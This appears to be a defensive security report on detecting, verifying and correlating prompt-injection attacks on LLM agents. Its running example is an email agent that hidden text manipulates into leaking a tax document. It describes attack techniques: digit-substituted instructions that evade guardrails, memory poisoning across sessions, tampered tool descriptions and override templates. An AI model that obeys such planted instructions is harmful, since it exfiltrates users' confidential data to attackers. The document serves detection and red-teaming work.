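Access to a model's internal states may not give earlier warning, either. Jia and colleagues trained simple classifiers on states from the first fifth of the model's reasoning. These classifiers predicted whether the agent would obey an injection about as well as classifiers that used weighted word counts from the text.

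### Operating-system sensors

When an agent uses a tool on its own machine, the tool's program has to make requests to the operating system, known as system calls, to open files, start processes and make network connections. A sensor in the operating system can record these calls whatever model or agent software is running. Kashyap and colleagues cite work in which attackers replaced some letters in planted instructions with digits. The altered text got past commercial guardrails, and the model still followed it. Altering the text this way doesn't change the system calls needed to carry out the instructions.

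The runtime sensor Argus records the user's task and checks whether later system calls fit it. It uses fixed checks for common behaviour and semantic analysis for unclear cases. When Argus finds a violation, it stops the process before the operation completes and sends the agent feedback so it can replan. It ends the session only after repeated violations. On a benchmark with 126 attack runs and 43 ordinary ones, its success rate against attacks ranged from 61% to 100% across four models, and agents kept about 97% to 98% of their usefulness.

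An agent's system calls reveal little about why it acted. Li and colleagues point out that conventional security software on employees' computers records an agent writing a file but not the prompt that led to it, so stealing credentials can look like saving a configuration file. *AgentSight* (2025) intercepts the agent's encrypted traffic as well as its system calls, so an investigator can compare the agent's apparent intent with its effects on the machine.

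King and colleagues tested whether system calls complement the evidence in an agent's prompt, tool descriptions and transcript. They ran each session in its own isolated container, so that every system call could be traced to a known session. The sensor recorded an average of about 3,500 events per session. Detectors could separate attacked from ordinary sessions using system calls alone, but they generally did better with both kinds of evidence, because each was weak on some attacks that the other handled well. For example, a tampered tool can secretly read a credentials file and send it out while the transcript looks normal, whereas a malicious instruction in a tool description is visible in the list of tools that the agent received.

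Remote tools are the biggest gap in runtime detection for an email agent. If the agent sends mail through a provider's online service, the mail goes out from the provider's servers. A sensor on the agent's machine may record only another encrypted connection to the usual provider.

### The email agent under each detector

Suppose the attack on the email agent succeeds in five steps:

1. The agent opens the unread messages, including the outsider's.
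2. It reasons about what to do next.
3. It searches for the tax document and opens it.
4. It calls the send tool with the document and the outsider's address.
5. It gives the employee an ordinary summary.

The table shows when each detector would probably raise its first alert. These are inferences from how the detectors work, and not test results.

| Detector | First alert | Main reason it could miss the attack |
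|---|---|---|
| Rule against sending attachments to unknown addresses | Step 4 | The attacker uses an address the firm already deals with |
| Model of the usual number of calls | None | One search and one message are normal |
| Classifier like Zavrak's | After step 5 | The session's content is too close to ordinary work |
| Monitor like AlignmentCheck | Step 2 or 3 | The request was broad, or the monitor is weak |
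| MindGuard | None | The instruction is in an email, not a tool description |
| Operating-system sensor | Probably none | A remote service sends the mail |

The monitor could alert first, but its evidence at step 3 is inconclusive. An agent summarising unread mail has good reason to open attachments, and the tax document might be one of them. The mismatch is much clearer by step 4, because the employee didn't ask the agent to send anything.

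A different version of the attack would change the table. If the attacker had put the instruction in the description of a calendar tool, MindGuard could flag the search at step 3. If the agent had saved the document on its own machine and uploaded it with a command, an operating-system sensor would have a good chance of detecting the upload. If the instruction had been to mark a deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary, as in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the rule about addresses would be useless. The monitor would be the most promising detector in that case, but it would have to detect an omission.

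### Stopping an action and finding it later

An alert at step 4 prevents the leak only if the system holds the call until the check finishes. An earlier alert would give defenders more time, and Jia and colleagues measured how much warning is possible. They replayed AgentDojo sessions up to the point where the agent read a planted instruction, then reran the rest several times. If every rerun had the same outcome, that outcome was effectively settled when the agent read the instruction.

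For Qwen3-8B without a reasoning step, 91% of the variation in outcomes was determined at that point. With reasoning, the figure fell to 62%, so more of the outcome depended on what the model wrote next. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning determined about a third of the remaining variation, and the first 70% determined about three fifths. The figures varied considerably between models.

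A monitor can sometimes intervene before the agent commits to obeying a planted instruction, but weak monitors couldn't predict whether it would obey. Given the first 30% of the reasoning in the banking tasks, GPT-4o did no better than chance at predicting which reruns from the same starting point would obey. Stronger monitors came much closer to the best achievable result. All of these monitors had been given the planted instruction, which a deployed monitor wouldn't have.

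Jia and colleagues also generated four possible continuations of the session and had a judge examine the tool calls in each. With GPT-5 as the judge, this method came very close to the best achievable result without revealing the planted instruction. It requires four extra agent runs and four judge calls at each checkpoint, plus a safe copy of the environment if the simulated actions take more than one turn. That much extra computation might be reasonable before an agent makes a large payment, but probably not before it sends each email.

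Review after the session can use slower methods and the complete trace, but it can't stop an attack. Zavrak classifies finished sessions, as do King and colleagues. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) also does this, and states that its detection rate counts hijacked sessions found afterwards, not actions prevented, so a detector that catches 90% of attacks in such a test may not prevent any leaks.

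Uber ran into this limit. Its sensor collects agent activity every hour, and Li and colleagues report that credentials had often left the company before an alert appeared. Uber then added its credential filter at a hook, a point in the coding agent's process where an outside program can inspect a prompt and block it. It kept the slower analysis, which averaged 18.5 seconds per task on Li and colleagues' benchmark, for review.

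A similar division would suit the email agent. The operator could hold each message to a new address for a few seconds while a monitor checks it against the employee's request. An hourly review could look for changes that staff can still reverse, such as a deadline email marked as read.

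## What penetration tests and red-team exercises add

Validation records and runtime alerts describe past sessions. A test finding describes an attack that testers got the agent to carry out, so it worked at least on the day of the test. That is useful to an analyst who has just received an alert, but testers usually write their reports for the people who will repair the agent.

For example, a report on the email agent might state that hidden text in a message can make the agent forward confidential documents, and recommend stronger filtering. That is enough to start a repair, but the analyst can't tell from it whether this morning's alert resembles the attack the testers ran, or whether the agent still has the weakness.

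### Turning a report into a record

The operator can ask testers to fill in a fixed set of fields for each attack path, alongside the written report. The entries below are for the email agent.

| Field | Example entry | What the analyst compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Hidden text in an email from outside | Source field of the validation record |
| Preconditions | Agent has the send tool, no approval step, user asks for a summary | Agent's settings and the user's request |
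| Tools abused | Mailbox search, send | Tool names in the trace |
| Expected trace | Agent reads the email, opens a document, sends it to an address found in the email | Order and arguments of the tool calls |
| Guardrail verdicts | Input check flagged it (0.81, threshold 0.70) without blocking | Verdicts in the live session |
| Successes over trials | 9 of 50 | Results of any replay |
| Versions | Model, system prompt, mail tool, guardrail policy | Versions now in use |
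| Repair status | Open, last tested 3 November | Log of changes since then |

The expected trace needs the most care. If it contains the testers' own address, it will never match a real attack. It should describe relations that stay the same when the attacker changes the wording, such as a recipient whose address appears in the email but not in the user's request. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, uses a similar method, with programs that check recipients, values and tools in the log of tool calls. Their results matched those of human annotators in 97.2% of sampled judgments. An operator could search live traces with the same kind of check. The benchmark also scores the user's task separately from the attack, which is worth copying because a hijacked agent may still finish the task.

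The number of successes recorded in a test depends partly on who or what grades the runs. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two automated judges graded the same 14,560 runs of an agent system. The first counted 819 full and 298 partial successes, and the second counted 772 full and 1,060 partial. They differed mainly on partial successes, and including these made the success rate 7.6% according to the first judge and 12.6% according to the second. The record should therefore state the rule for success and who or what applied it.

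It should also describe the wording of the attack, because an agent may resist one type of wording and obey another. Chen and colleagues sort their attacks into types, including a plain statement of the attacker's goal, a demand to ignore earlier instructions, and text formatted to look like a system message.

Reports of flaws in AI products can easily omit version details. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems that outsiders can use to report such flaws. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version and the channel through which the reporter used it, but most of the systems collected only the model's name or left the rest to free text. The researchers built a form that produces machine-readable reports, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The form is meant for reports to developers and other organisations, so an operator's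 internal record would need extra fields for the agent's own tools and guardrails.

### Matching an alert with a finding

Kruegel and colleagues distinguish passive from active alert verification. Passive verification uses information that defenders gathered before the alert, such as a list of the software on each machine. Active verification gathers information afterwards, for example by scanning the machine. Looking up a test finding is passive. It takes seconds and doesn't disturb the agent, but the finding may be out of date.

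Suppose an alert shows that the email agent has sent an attachment to an unknown address. The analyst searches for open findings with the same entry point and tools, and finds the one in the table. The agent's settings haven't changed since the test, so the analyst moves the alert to the top of the queue. The strength of the match as evidence of an attack depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often such matches occur in attacked sessions than in ordinary ones. An alert with no matching finding should keep its usual priority, since testers try only a small share of possible attacks.

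The match needn't be exact. Attacks that CAISI and its British partners wrote for a simulated office workspace also worked in simulated travel, Slack and banking settings, so a finding recorded for one agent may apply to another that reads the same kind of content. It seems reasonable to require the same entry point and abused tool, and to treat the other fields as supporting evidence.

Passive information can also lower an alert's priority, but some of it is much more reliable than the rest. The leak was impossible if the agent had no send tool in that session. If the operator's only repair was a new filter or an instruction to ignore hidden text, the attack is less likely to work but still possible. The repair field should record which kind of repair the operator made.

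### The Snort and Nessus experiments

In 2004, Kruegel and colleagues tested combining alerts with vulnerability checks on ordinary networks. They connected Snort, which inspects network traffic for known attacks, to Nessus, which scans machines for known weaknesses. When Snort raised an alert, the tool looked for a Nessus test with the same CVE number, an identifier from a public list of software vulnerabilities, and ran that test against the machine under attack. It then tagged the alert as successful or unsuccessful, or as undetermined if Nessus had no suitable test.

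The first experiment used an attacking machine and a target on which the researchers had installed known vulnerabilities. Snort alone raised 6,659 alerts. With verification it reported only the 24 real ones, and a manual check found no false alarms. The set-up was rather favourable to the tool, because Nessus generated part of the attack traffic that it later helped to verify. A scanner is likely to have a test that matches an attack it generates.

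In the second experiment, the researchers connected two decoy machines to the internet for 14 days and waited for real attacks. Both ran many services with known vulnerabilities.

| Decoy machine | Alerts | Tagged as failed attacks | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 164,415 | 161,166 (98.0%) | 3,249 |
| Windows | 79,198 | 78,785 (99.5%) | 413 |

These percentages follow from the counts, but the paper prints 98.3% and 99.4%. Kruegel and colleagues checked the tags by hand and concluded that all the tagged attacks had failed. They could do this reliably because most of the attacks targeted services the machines did not run.

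The remaining 3,662 alerts were not necessarily successful attacks, because an alert was left without the "unsuccessful" tag if Nessus either found the machine vulnerable or had no test to run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that verification can discard failed attacks, but much weaker evidence that it can confirm successful ones.

Operators of agents shouldn't expect to discard 98% of their alerts this way. Many of the alerts on the decoys came from worms and scans for open proxy servers, which go to any machine they can reach, including those they can't affect. Some planted instructions will also reach agents they can't affect, such as an email that tells an assistant to use a payment tool it doesn't have. But most email agents can search and send mail, so an attack that needs only those tools will rarely be impossible.

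### Why agents are harder to verify

The first difficulty is the lack of exact identifiers. A bug in a mail connector may have a CVE number, but a model's tendency to obey hidden text usually doesn't. Promptfoo's *Adaptive Web Agent Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in a security company's catalogue, has an internal number and a warning that this number is not an official CVE identifier. The entry lists three models on which researchers tested the weakness, which affects web-browsing agents and is broad enough that two analysts could easily disagree about whether a live attack belongs under it.

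Identifiers didn't solve the matching problem for network security either. Gula (2003), in *how to verify whether an attack attempt is successful?*, estimated that about 40% of the events from three intrusion detectors could be matched directly to a vulnerability through CVE numbers. Events such as port scans and repeated password guesses have no particular vulnerability to match. For agents, the analyst has to compare entry points, tools and traces and judge how similar they are.

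The second difficulty is that an attack on an agent can succeed or fail by chance. CAISI's tests showed that repeating a failed attack can be enough, and that new attacks can work on a model that resists most older ones. So agents don't fit Kruegel and colleagues' argument that if the basic version of an attack fails when Nessus tries it, a more sophisticated version will very probably fail too. That argument was their reason for thinking their tool was unlikely to suppress alerts about real attacks often.

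Failed trials still set an upper limit on how often an attack is likely to work. Suppose testers try one planted email 50 times and the agent ignores it every time. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate per try is therefore 5.8%, because at any higher rate the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

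If an attacker sends the email to 20 colleagues and each try independently has a 5.8% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.058)^20, or about 70%. The true chance could be much lower, but the test result doesn't rule out 70%. Lowering the bound to 1% per try would take about 300 trials without a success, and at that rate 20 tries would still give the attacker an 18% chance.

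Some researchers report zero successes this way. Chen and colleagues give an upper bound of 8.8% for no successes in 40 runs, and *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives 2.6% for none in 144. Both use the two-sided Wilson interval, which gives a slightly higher bound of 7.1% for no successes in 50 trials.

The assumption of independence matters a lot over many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Presumably some targets resisted almost every attempt, so repetition helped less than the formula predicts. But an attacker who rewrites the email after each failure may do better than one who keeps sending the same text.

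The bound also applies only to the wording the testers used. In *Learning to Inject*, the template that told the model to ignore its previous instructions had no successes in 144 cases on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another template succeeded in 3.4% of cases on the same model, with an interval extending to 7.9%. *The Framing Gap* (2026) identifies three sources of variation in its success rates, including wording, and notes that its confidence intervals capture only one.

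Tests in which no attack succeeds are becoming more common as models improve. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against browser agents running Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. If each scenario is an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 2.3%. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on the same model succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. An operator using such a model can reasonably expect fewer successful attacks, but should still investigate an alert that shows the agent sending a document to a stranger.

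### Checking what happened and replaying the attack

After an alert, the analyst should first establish what the agent did, using evidence from outside the agent where possible. Zhou, Carlson and Bishop, in *Verify Results of Network Intrusion Alerts Using Lightweight Protocol Analysis*, used web servers' responses to judge whether attacks on them had succeeded. A "404 Not Found" code, for instance, usually meant that the attack had targeted a program the server didn't have. If the response was ambiguous, they recommended assuming that the attack had succeeded.

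The same approach suits the email agent. If the mail service rejected the message, the document didn't leave, although the agent still followed the attacker's instructions. If the service accepted it, the analyst should assume the document was sent. This method works only if the attacker can't control the response the analyst checks, so the agent's reply to the employee is poor evidence.

*ATLANTIDES*, by Bolzoni, Crispo and Etalle, also avoids the need for vulnerability identifiers. The system held each alert about incoming traffic and passed it on only if the server's output looked abnormal or didn't arrive within 60 seconds. False alarms fell by 50% to 100% in seven of eight benchmarks. An agent's operators could similarly hold a flag on an email until the agent makes an unusual tool call. This would miss attacks in which the agent's behaviour looks normal, so operators should use it to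 rank alerts rather than delete them.

A replay can then show whether the email can hijack the agent, which matters if forty colleagues received it. Staff set up a copy of the agent with the same model version, system prompt, tool descriptions and guardrail policy, and give it an invented mailbox. CAISI's tests used simulated tools, with an isolated Linux environment in place of the user's computer. The copy should have no internet connection, because a successful replay could otherwise email the attacker or open a web page that reveals the investigation.

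Each replay also needs a comparison without the attack. *The Framing Gap* pairs a clean web page with a poisoned one and counts an attack as successful only if the agent leaks data after reading the poisoned page and behaves safely after reading the clean one. For the email agent, staff could run the message 50 times as it arrived and 50 times with the hidden text removed. If the agent sends out the tax document in 12 of the first 50 runs and none of the others, the hidden text is almost certainly the cause. If the counts are 12 and 11, the cause is probably the visible message or the agent's settings.

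If the forty colleagues' agents had similar settings and requests, a result of 12 in 50 would suggest that nine or ten of them had obeyed, so staff should check all forty sessions straight away. A result of 0 in 50 would make those checks less urgent. It would not rule out a successful attack in the session that raised the alert, because the trace and the mail server's log are better evidence of what happened there.

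Attackers can also exploit active verification. Kruegel and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately trigger an alert so that the scanner's test crashes a service. An agent's operator would be more likely to face a large bill, since every suspicious email could set off a hundred model runs. Kruegel and colleagues stored each result for a while to avoid repeating scans, but noted that old results make active verification less useful. An operator could store the number of successes and trials for each content hash, add new runs to these counts, and reset them whenever the model or tools change.

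### Which detectors saw each attack

Replaying the testers' attacks shows which detectors flag them. Live records alone can't show this, because an attack that every detector misses produces no alert.

Staff should turn blocking off in the copy but keep logging every verdict, because an attack that a guardrail blocks at the input never reaches the runtime detectors. They should also leave out runs in which the agent ignored the attack, since a runtime detector that raises no alert in those runs hasn't missed anything. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) takes a similar precaution with input detectors. It runs missed attacks through live models to see whether the models follow them, and subtracts the rate at which the models behave the same way without an attack.

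The table shows invented results for 40 attacks, all of which hijacked the copy of the email agent.

| | Runtime alert | No runtime alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation flag | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| No validation flag | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The two kinds of detector together caught 32 of the 40 attacks, but a rule that required both signals would have caught only 15. Ten of the 25 attacks that raised a runtime alert had no validation flag, so an analyst who dismissed runtime alerts whenever the email had passed its input check would have missed those 10.

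Testers need to record which detectors caught each attack, because separate totals don't show how many attacks both missed. If the operator knew only that validation caught 22 of 40 attacks and runtime detection caught 25, the number missed by both could be anything from 0 to 15. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an estimate of about seven, but this assumes that the detectors miss attacks independently. An attack that imitates ordinary office work might get past both for the same reason.

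Forty attacks are also too few for precise figures. The eight missed by both are 20% of the total, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 35%. *Confidently Wrong* doesn't estimate the severity of a detector's misses when there are fewer than ten. And the testers choose the attacks, so if a dozen of them are variations on the same hidden sentence, the table will mostly measure how well the detectors handle that sentence.

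The eight missed attacks are worth reading individually. If five of them came through a calendar tool's description, which no guardrail checks, the operator needs a check on that route. If they passed an existing check with scores just below the threshold, the operator could try a lower threshold and measure the extra false alarms.

### When a finding goes out of date

A test result applies to the versions tested. *Decision Hijacking* (2026), which tests a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions, required one exact model version for its main experiments and treated any mismatch as a failure. An operator could similarly mark a stored finding as "needs retest" when the model, system prompt, tools, permissions or guardrail policy changes. Until someone repeats the test, the finding should count as neither open nor repaired. Developers sometimes update a hosted model without changing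 the name that operators use to call it, so the record should include the exact version where the provider supplies it.

An old finding can overstate the risk once an agent switches to a new model. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. But a newer model doesn't always improve on every measure. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, while its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of two earlier models.

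New tools can affect an agent's vulnerability to attack more than a new model does. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If an operator gives the email agent a browser, a clean result from the earlier test no longer provides much reassurance.

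A retest after a repair needs enough trials to detect a difference. The attack in the sample record worked in 9 of 50 trials. If the repair had done nothing, 50 failed attacks in a row would be extremely unlikely, so that result would be convincing evidence of an improvement. The same result would be weaker evidence if the attack had originally worked in only 1 of 50 trials. An attack with a true success rate of 2% would fail in all 50 retest trials 36% of the time even without a repair. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 150 trials. Automated attackers, such as the one OpenAI uses against its browser agent, make that many trials more practical.

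### Labelling test traffic

If test traffic isn't labeled, an analyst may suspend the live agent in response to an exercise, or count the testers' emails when estimating how often outsiders attack. Kruegel and colleagues had the same problem with the Nessus vulnerability scanner, and say that defenders must exclude the alerts its scans trigger before combining alerts into incidents.

The label identifying an email as an authorised test should be kept in a register that neither the agent nor the people sending it mail can change. If the label were in the email, an attacker could copy it, and the model might behave differently after reading it. For each test, the register could list the sending account, the target mailbox, the start and end times, a keyed hash of the planted message, and the address to which a hijacked agent would send the document. The testers should control that address,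 and the document should be a fake.

The detectors should treat test traffic like any other traffic, and only the analyst or the SIEM should consult the register, after the alert. This keeps the coverage results accurate and makes the exercise harder for an attacker to exploit. The SIEM should label a session as a test only when every detail matches the register, because ignoring all alerts from the target mailbox on the day of the test would let anyone who learned the date attack it undetected. If the agent sends a real document, or sends the fake one to an address that isn't in the register, the analyst should treat the session as an attack.

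Some red-team exercises also test the analysts, who then can't have access to the register. One person outside the exercise should hold it and be ready to step in before the analysts suspend an agent that other staff depend on. When the exercise ends, the testers should delete the emails they planted. An email agent may search old messages, so a forgotten test email could hijack it weeks after the end time in the register.

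## Joining the three records into one incident

A guardrail flag, a runtime alert and a test finding can all concern the same attack without sharing an identifier. The guardrail may log a session number, the mail server may log a sending account, and the testers may record only a description of what they did. An analyst can match these records by hand for one suspicious email. With hundreds of agents, the SIEM has to do most of the matching, and a matching rule that is too loose will combine unrelated events.

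### The procedure

The analyst or the SIEM works through five steps:

1. Convert the records to the same field names, identifiers and time zone.
2. Link the records that belong to the same session, or to sessions that received the same planted text.
3. Check that the agent read the suspect text before it took the suspect action.
4. Compare the linked events with the register of authorised tests and with open test findings.
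5. Give the incident a status, and note the evidence for it.

Suppose the email agent's guardrail flags the outsider's message at 08:02:11 universal time, under session 41. The mail server logs the outgoing tax document at 09:03:05 local time, which is an hour ahead, under the account "mail-agent-7". Converting both times to the same zone reduces the apparent gap from about an hour to 54 seconds. The account name is harder to match to a session if several sessions use the account at once. The mail tool can solve this by recording the server's message identifier in the trace whenever it sends an email, which links the server's entry to exactly one session.

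| Key | What it links | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Session ID | Checks, model calls and tool calls in one session | Misses an attack that continues in a later session |
| Trace ID | Operations that handle one request | The next request in the same session may have a new ID |
| Agent ID and version | The session with the agent's permissions and test findings | Many sessions run the same agent |
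| Content hash | Sessions that received the same text | Rewording breaks the link, and ordinary newsletters create false ones |
| User or application name | Events in roughly the same place | Unrelated sessions share it |

It makes sense to start with the narrowest key, the session ID, which connects the flag with the outgoing document. The content hash then identifies the colleagues who received the same email. The agent's ID and version lead to the relevant test findings, but they shouldn't be the only link between events, because the email agent may be running forty sessions at once.

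Time order rules out some coincidences. If the agent sent the document at 8:01 and opened the outsider's email at 8:02, the email didn't cause the leak. The analyst should compare the time the model received the text with the time it called the tool, and ignore the times the detectors reported, because a background scanner might not flag the 8:02 email until 8:20. Clocks on different machines can also disagree by a few seconds, so the order of entries in a single trace is more reliable than timestamps from two systems.

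The right order alone is weak evidence. If the agent read twenty emails before sending the document, all twenty pass the test. The link is much stronger if something from one email appears in the tool call, such as a recipient's address that the user never mentioned. Zavrak's session graphs linked one tool's result to a later tool's arguments in the same way. Looking for copied text won't work when the instruction is to delete a message or leave it out of a summary, because the agent copies nothing. In those cases, a replay with the hidden text removed is a better check.

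Five statuses cover most incidents: ordinary activity, authorised test, attempt, active exploitation and undetermined. The "undetermined" status stops staff from recording a missing log as a failed attack.

### Shared identifiers in OpenTelemetry

The links depend on software recording the identifiers. OpenTelemetry, the open monitoring standard, gives different products a common way to record them. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation such as a model call. Spans from the same request share a trace ID, and each can include the ID of a parent span, so a tool call can be linked to the agent run that made it.

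OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for AI systems. `gen_ai.conversation.id` identifies the session, `gen_ai.agent.id` and `gen_ai.agent.version` identify the agent, and `gen_ai.response.id` identifies one model output. The conversation ID is probably the most useful for an investigation, because a session may contain several requests with different trace IDs.

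The conventions also help distinguish the tool calls a model generates from those that run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls that end in a tool request, while the operation name `execute_tool` marks the tool running. If the trace has a request to send an email but no matching execution, a guardrail may have blocked it, or the software may have failed to record the execution, so the analyst should also check the mail server.

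Software can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still omit the conversation ID, because *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* requires it only when it is available. Instrumentation, the code that produces these records, should fill in the ID when it is readily available, for example because the agent framework manages the conversation history. Developers who manage the history themselves can choose whether to add the ID to their spans and logs. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, requires the ID on every span in a conversation because its product groups agent activity by conversation. Honeycomb also says each agent in a group should have its own name.

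The website software Drupal had a typical version of this problem. Its AI tools stored the links between calls in tags with undocumented prefixes, according to *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*. Each dashboard had to interpret the prefixes separately, and existing dashboards could not read new ones. The proposed fix was to copy these links into the standard conversation field.

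Some guardrail products already link their flags directly to the agent's model calls. Splunk's *Instrument your AI agent with OpenTelemetry Cisco AI Defense* describes a set-up in which those calls pass through Cisco's guardrail service. The service gives each event an ID, and Splunk's library copies the ID onto the span for that model call as `gen_ai.security.event_id`, so an analyst can find the exact call behind a flag without comparing times. In this mode the library copies only the ID. The details of the risk come from the guardrail server, so the operator has to keep the server's records as well.

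In its agent library, Microsoft instead recommends recording each guardrail check as a child span of the operation it protects, such as a model call or a tool call. If three guardrails examine the same outgoing email, each can have its own span under the tool call that sends it.

Runtime alerts have no agreed equivalent yet. In May 2026, the developer eeee2345 proposed standard fields in *OTEP* for the matching rule, its ruleset, the severity, the action taken and an optional correlation ID. A maintainer said the work belonged in another repository, and the developer closed the proposal to continue there. GitHub's automated reviewer noted that the correlation ID adds little inside a single trace, where parent and child spans are already connected, but could connect an alert that another system raises later to the trace.

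The rest of the vocabulary isn't settled either. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved its AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's guidance is for existing instrumentation to keep its old version of the conventions by default and let users opt in to the latest, so two libraries in the same agent may use different names for the same thing. For instance, Splunk's library writes the provider under `gen_ai.system`, while the newer conventions use `gen_ai.provider.name`. A SIEM rule that searches for only one name will silently miss the other library's records.

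Tool calls cause more trouble because their parameters have a different structure every time, as Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) points out. The recipient field may be `to` in one mail tool and `address` in another. The operator needs a small translation table for each tool that can send data out or change it.

OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that connecting each new agent framework to the conventions takes substantial engineering time. It describes using a team of AI agents for much of this work, with engineers reviewing the results. Hosted agents are also becoming easier to trace. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that exports OpenTelemetry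 traces from its platform, including from the agents it hosts for customers.

### When an attack continues in a later session

Suppose the email agent keeps notes between sessions. On Monday it reads an outsider's email and saves a preference for copying tax documents to an "archive" address. On Thursday the employee asks it to file some documents, and it sends one to the outsider. The malicious email and the outgoing document are in sessions with different IDs, and a rule that joins events within an hour won't connect them. A content hash won't either if the agent wrote the preference in its own words.

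The operator can close this gap by logging memory like any other tool. When the agent saves a note, the log should record the note's ID, the session that wrote it and the messages the agent had read by then. When a later session loads the note, the log should record the same ID. The analyst can then trace the Thursday email to the note, the Monday session and the outsider. OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.data_source.id` identifies a data source, so an operator would probably need an extra field for individual notes.

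The Monday session also has to be reclassified from an attempt to the start of active exploitation, because the planted text had already made the agent save a false preference. An analyst who saw a flagged email and no suspicious outgoing message would reasonably have recorded an attempt, so writes to memory should have their own runtime alerts.

A second agent can break the link in a similar way. Suppose a research agent reads a poisoned web page and passes a summary to the email agent. If the research agent calls the email agent directly, the software can pass the conversation and trace IDs with the request. If it leaves the summary in a shared folder, the email agent will start a new trace when it opens the file, and only an ID stored with the file will connect the two traces. OpenTelemetry's span links connect operations in different traces, and eeee2345 left open whether the proposed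 correlation ID should be a span link.

Following every possible link would make the incident too broad. If 300 sessions loaded the poisoned note, staff should search all 300, but most may have involved no tax documents and no change in the agent's behaviour. The incident should include the sessions where the agent acted on the note and list the others only as exposed.

### Deciding what the combination means

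Once the SIEM has linked the events, a flag, an alert and a matching finding can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. A finding matches if it is open and has the same entry point and tools as the live session. The table applies once the analyst has ruled out an authorised test. The table is based on how the records work, not on test results.

| Validation flag | Runtime alert | Matching finding | Likely explanation | Status and next step |
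|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A known attack has worked | Treat as active exploitation: suspend the tool, then confirm in the trace |
| Yes | Yes | No | A new attack, or two unrelated events | Undetermined: check whether the action used anything from the flagged text |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent resisted, or the runtime detector missed it | Attempt: read the trace if the detector missed this attack in tests |
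| Yes | No | No | A failed attack or a false alarm | Attempt, unless the text proves harmless |
| No | Yes | Yes | A known attack got past the guardrail | Treat as active exploitation if testers saw the same pass |
| No | Yes | No | An unchecked route, a new attack or unusual work | Undetermined: compare the action with the user's request |
| No | No | Yes | A vulnerable agent with no sign of attack | Ordinary, unless both detectors are known to miss this attack |
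| No | No | No | Routine work | Ordinary: review a small sample |

The guardrail verdicts in the matching penetration-test finding determine whether an analyst can reasonably lower a runtime alert's priority because the guardrail passed the email. If the testers' attack passed the guardrail every time, a repeat of that attack would pass too, so the pass gives no reason to doubt the alert.

A live session may also lack a flag that the test finding had. In the sample finding for the email agent, the input check flagged the hidden text with a score of 0.81. If a live session matches that finding in every other respect but has no flag, the attacker may have reworded the text, someone may have loosened the policy, or the check may not have run. The alert still needs urgent attention, and the missing flag needs to be explained separately.

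The absence of a runtime alert can mislead in the same way. In the invented results, seven of the 40 successful test attacks raised a flag but no runtime alert, and an analyst who treated that combination as a failed attack would have missed them. If the penetration-test finding shows that the runtime detector missed the attack in testing, the analyst should open the trace even without an alert.

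Both detectors missed another eight of the 40 attacks. When one of these eight succeeds, the session has no flag and no alert. The operator can use the test finding to start an investigation, rather than to support an existing one, by searching stored sessions for the expected trace recorded in the finding.

A flag and an alert in the same session can also be a coincidence. If the guardrail wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails and the agent reads twenty in a session, about 18% of ordinary sessions will contain a false flag, assuming the errors are independent. A false runtime alert would then have about the same chance of appearing alongside a false flag. This is the main reason to check whether the suspect action used the flagged text, particularly when no test finding describes the route.

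### Microsoft's Sentinel queries

The queries that singhabhi published for Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, show how easily a join can go wrong. One query combines failed security checks in an application's log with alerts from Microsoft Defender for AI Services, which is close to joining validation records with runtime alerts. singhabhi writes that when the code and the platform both flag "the same user, confidence is very high", and rates the result's severity as critical.

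The query joins failed checks and warnings from the last hour with Defender alerts from the same hour wherever the application's name in the log equals the cloud resource named in the alert. It doesn't compare users, so it can join records about different people. Suppose one employee pastes a news story about prompt injection into the firm's chatbot at 9:05, and the text fails the check. At 9:50, Defender raises an alert about a different employee's session with the same chatbot. The query will return the first employee's name and network address next to the title of the second employee's alert.

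The query doesn't check the order of events either, so an alert at 9:05 would match a failed check at 9:50. The output includes the time of the log entry but not the time of the alert, so the analyst can't see the problem without going back to the sources. The query would also return every possible pair, so twenty failed checks and three alerts in an hour on a busy application would produce 60 critical results. If the application's log uses a different name from the cloud resource, the query will return nothing.

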